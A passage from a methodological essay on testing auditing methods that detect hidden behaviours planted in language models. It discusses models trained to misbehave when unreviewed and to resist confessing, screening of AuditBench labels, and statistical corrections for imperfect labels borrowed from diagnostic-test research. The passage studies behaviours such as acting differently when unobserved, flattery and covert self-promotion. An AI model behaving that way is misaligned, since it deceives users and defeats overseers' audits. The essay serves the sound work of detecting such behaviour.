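3. She measures how strongly the model now shows the behaviour on new prompts, and divides this by its score when all the parameters can change.
4. She repeats the procedure on a model that she believes lacks the behaviour, or on the same model with unrelated behaviours.

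A model that already shows the behaviour in some situations only has to extend it to others, so training a few parameters should be enough. A model without the behaviour has more to learn. If the fraction of parameters trained is too small, neither model learns anything, and if it is too large, both learn the behaviour and the difference disappears.

The fraction of parameters updated can determine whether the method appears to fail. Kane and colleagues built five models that misbehave only when the system prompt indicates that nobody reviews their answers. When they updated 5% of the parameters, four models recovered nearly all of their hidden behaviour. The fifth, which leaves long lists unfinished as it was trained to, did not. The gap between this model and its control was largest when they updated 10% to 50%. A researcher who had tried only 5% and had no control model might have concluded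 that the method can't detect this behaviour.

For a test on models that others had built, Kane and colleagues turned to AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, which had learned their behaviours from conversations and then gone through the stronger training against confessing. Before using them, they checked whether the models really showed their behaviours. They preregistered two criteria, meaning that they fixed them in advance:

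- the model shows the behaviour in more than 50% of its responses to trigger prompts;
- the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the gap between this rate and the original Qwen3-14B's is above 20 percentage points.

Seven of the 13 models passed. Those that failed included the models meant to flatter users, to defer to users who are wrong, to promote themselves and to favour Russian interests. Kane and colleagues then ran their method on the seven that passed, and it distinguished each of them from the original model.

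Sheshadri and colleagues had reported that their Qwen models display the hidden behaviours. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because failing the screen doesn't prove that a behaviour is absent. A model that shows its behaviour on 45% of trigger prompts, while the original model never does, fails the first criterion but clearly has the behaviour. If the original model shows a behaviour on more than 80% of the prompts, no planted model can pass the second criterion, because the gap can't reach 20 points.

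The judge's instructions can also affect the score. For the model that favours Russian interests, Kane and colleagues told the judge to look at the direction of the conclusion and to give 0 to a balanced answer with a neutral or pro-Western conclusion. A model that slants its arguments slightly but reaches a neutral conclusion could therefore score 0, even though the AuditBench label describes a subtle preference.

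So 7/13 is the share of these models whose behaviour was easy to confirm, and the share that have the behaviour is probably higher. The 7/13 figure also can't be used as *r* in the main AuditBench results, which come from Llama models. These models all showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did, but that is a weaker requirement than the screen.

### Correcting a measured hit rate

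If some labels are false, a method's measured hit rate mixes two kinds of model. Let *h* be the share of planted models in which the method reports the labelled property, *s* its true hit rate on models that have the property, and *f* the rate at which it reports the property in models that lack it. Then

*h* = *rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*, and therefore *s* = (*h* − (1 − *r*)*f*) / *r*

Suppose a method reports the labelled behaviour in half of a set of planted models, and in 5% of models without the behaviour. If every label is correct, the method's true hit rate, *s*, is 0.50. If only 7 in 13 are correct, *s* = (0.50 − 0.46 × 0.05) / 0.54, or about 0.89. The same result could therefore come from a mediocre method or a very good one, depending on how many labels are correct.

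Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an older, imperfect one. *On determining the sensitivity and specificity of a new diagnostic test* (Habibzadeh, 2022) works through an invented example with 600 people. The older test is positive for 150 of them, and the new test agrees in 107 of those cases, or 71%. But the older test's known error rates imply that only about 102 of the 150 are really ill. Correcting for this, and for the new test's own false alarms, raises the new test's estimated hit rate to 95%. The corrected estimate is less precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 100%, compared with 90% to 100% in a smaller example that uses a perfect reference test.

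Correcting for an imperfect reference can change a practical decision. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, reanalysed a study of a cell test for precancerous changes in patients with HIV. The reference was a biopsy, which misses about a quarter of cases. Measured against the biopsy, the cell test detected 65% of cases. One standard correction raised this estimate to 89%, and another lowered it to 50%. In simulations with known truth, the first correction was accurate and the second consistently underestimated the share of cases detected.

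Both corrections assume that the two tests' errors are independent. If the new test tends to be wrong on the same patients as the reference, neither correction is reliable, as Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also found in their simulations. The equivalent assumption for planted models is that the method's false-hit rate is the same on a failed plant as on a model where no plant was attempted. This is doubtful, because a model that never acquired the behaviour has still been through the training meant to instil it. The method could pick up traces of that training and report a behaviour that isn't there.

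The table gives the true hit rate implied by a measured rate of 0.50 under different assumptions.

| Share of correct labels | True hit rate if *f* = 0.05 | True hit rate if *f* = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 13 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 of 13 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 7 of 13 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| 6 of 13 | 1.03 | 0.62 |

An estimate of 1.03 is impossible, so at least one of the numbers behind it must be wrong or affected by chance. Reclassifying a single model moves the estimate from 0.89 to 1.03. If traces cause false hits in 40% of the failed plants, the correction matters much less. With 7 of 13 labels correct, the method would still miss about 40% of the behaviours that are actually present.

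Researchers can measure *f* by running the method on control models, but they may be unsure about those as well. Kane and colleagues describe their controls as models or behaviours for which they have no reason to expect a hidden behaviour. For one test, they relied on an earlier large-scale search, which had found prompts that make a Qwen model claim to have run code it never ran, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. After they updated 5% of the parameters, the model recovered 64% of the full effect for the first behaviour and none for the other two. This agrees with the search, but a search can miss prompts. If a control did have the behaviour, a method that correctly reported it would be counted as wrong. Kane and colleagues state that they haven't established their method's rates of false hits or misses.

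Label corrections are also easy to abuse, because researchers have more reason to look for faults in the labels when their method scores badly than when it scores well. Preregistered criteria like those of Kane and colleagues are a partial safeguard, since the researchers decide which labels to trust before they see how the method scores.

### What screening costs

Removing the doubtful models makes a failure easier to interpret. If a method misses a behaviour that the model shows on most trigger prompts, a wrong label is not a plausible explanation. The failure is also stronger evidence against the method, because a method that misses strong behaviours will probably miss weaker ones, which should be harder to find.

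The same screening inflates success rates. Suppose a method finds 90% of strongly planted behaviours and 30% of weak ones. It would score about 90% on the seven AuditBench models that passed the screen, but about 62% on all 13 if the other six had weak versions of their behaviours. Kane and colleagues' seven successes in seven attempts have this limitation, and the sample is also small. A method with a true hit rate of 65% on such models would have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding seven times in a row.

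A medical test evaluated mostly on severe cases looks more sensitive than it will be in ordinary use, which researchers call spectrum bias. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* illustrates this by deliberately dropping the 241 of its 856 observations that had intermediate antibody results, leaving only clear positives and negatives. Screening models with planted behaviours by how clearly they show those behaviours selects cases in a similar way, although for a good reason.

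Researchers can avoid choosing between doubtful labels and easy cases by measuring how strongly each model shows its behaviour and reporting the method's results by strength. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes a laboratory study in which police-trained examiners tried to identify who had taken a drug. For every drug given at more than one dose, they did worse at the lower dose. Researchers could likewise plant a behaviour at several strengths, so that one model shows it on 80% of trigger prompts, another on 40% and another on 10%. If the method finds the first two and misses the third, the researcher learns roughly how strong a behaviour has to be before the method detects it.
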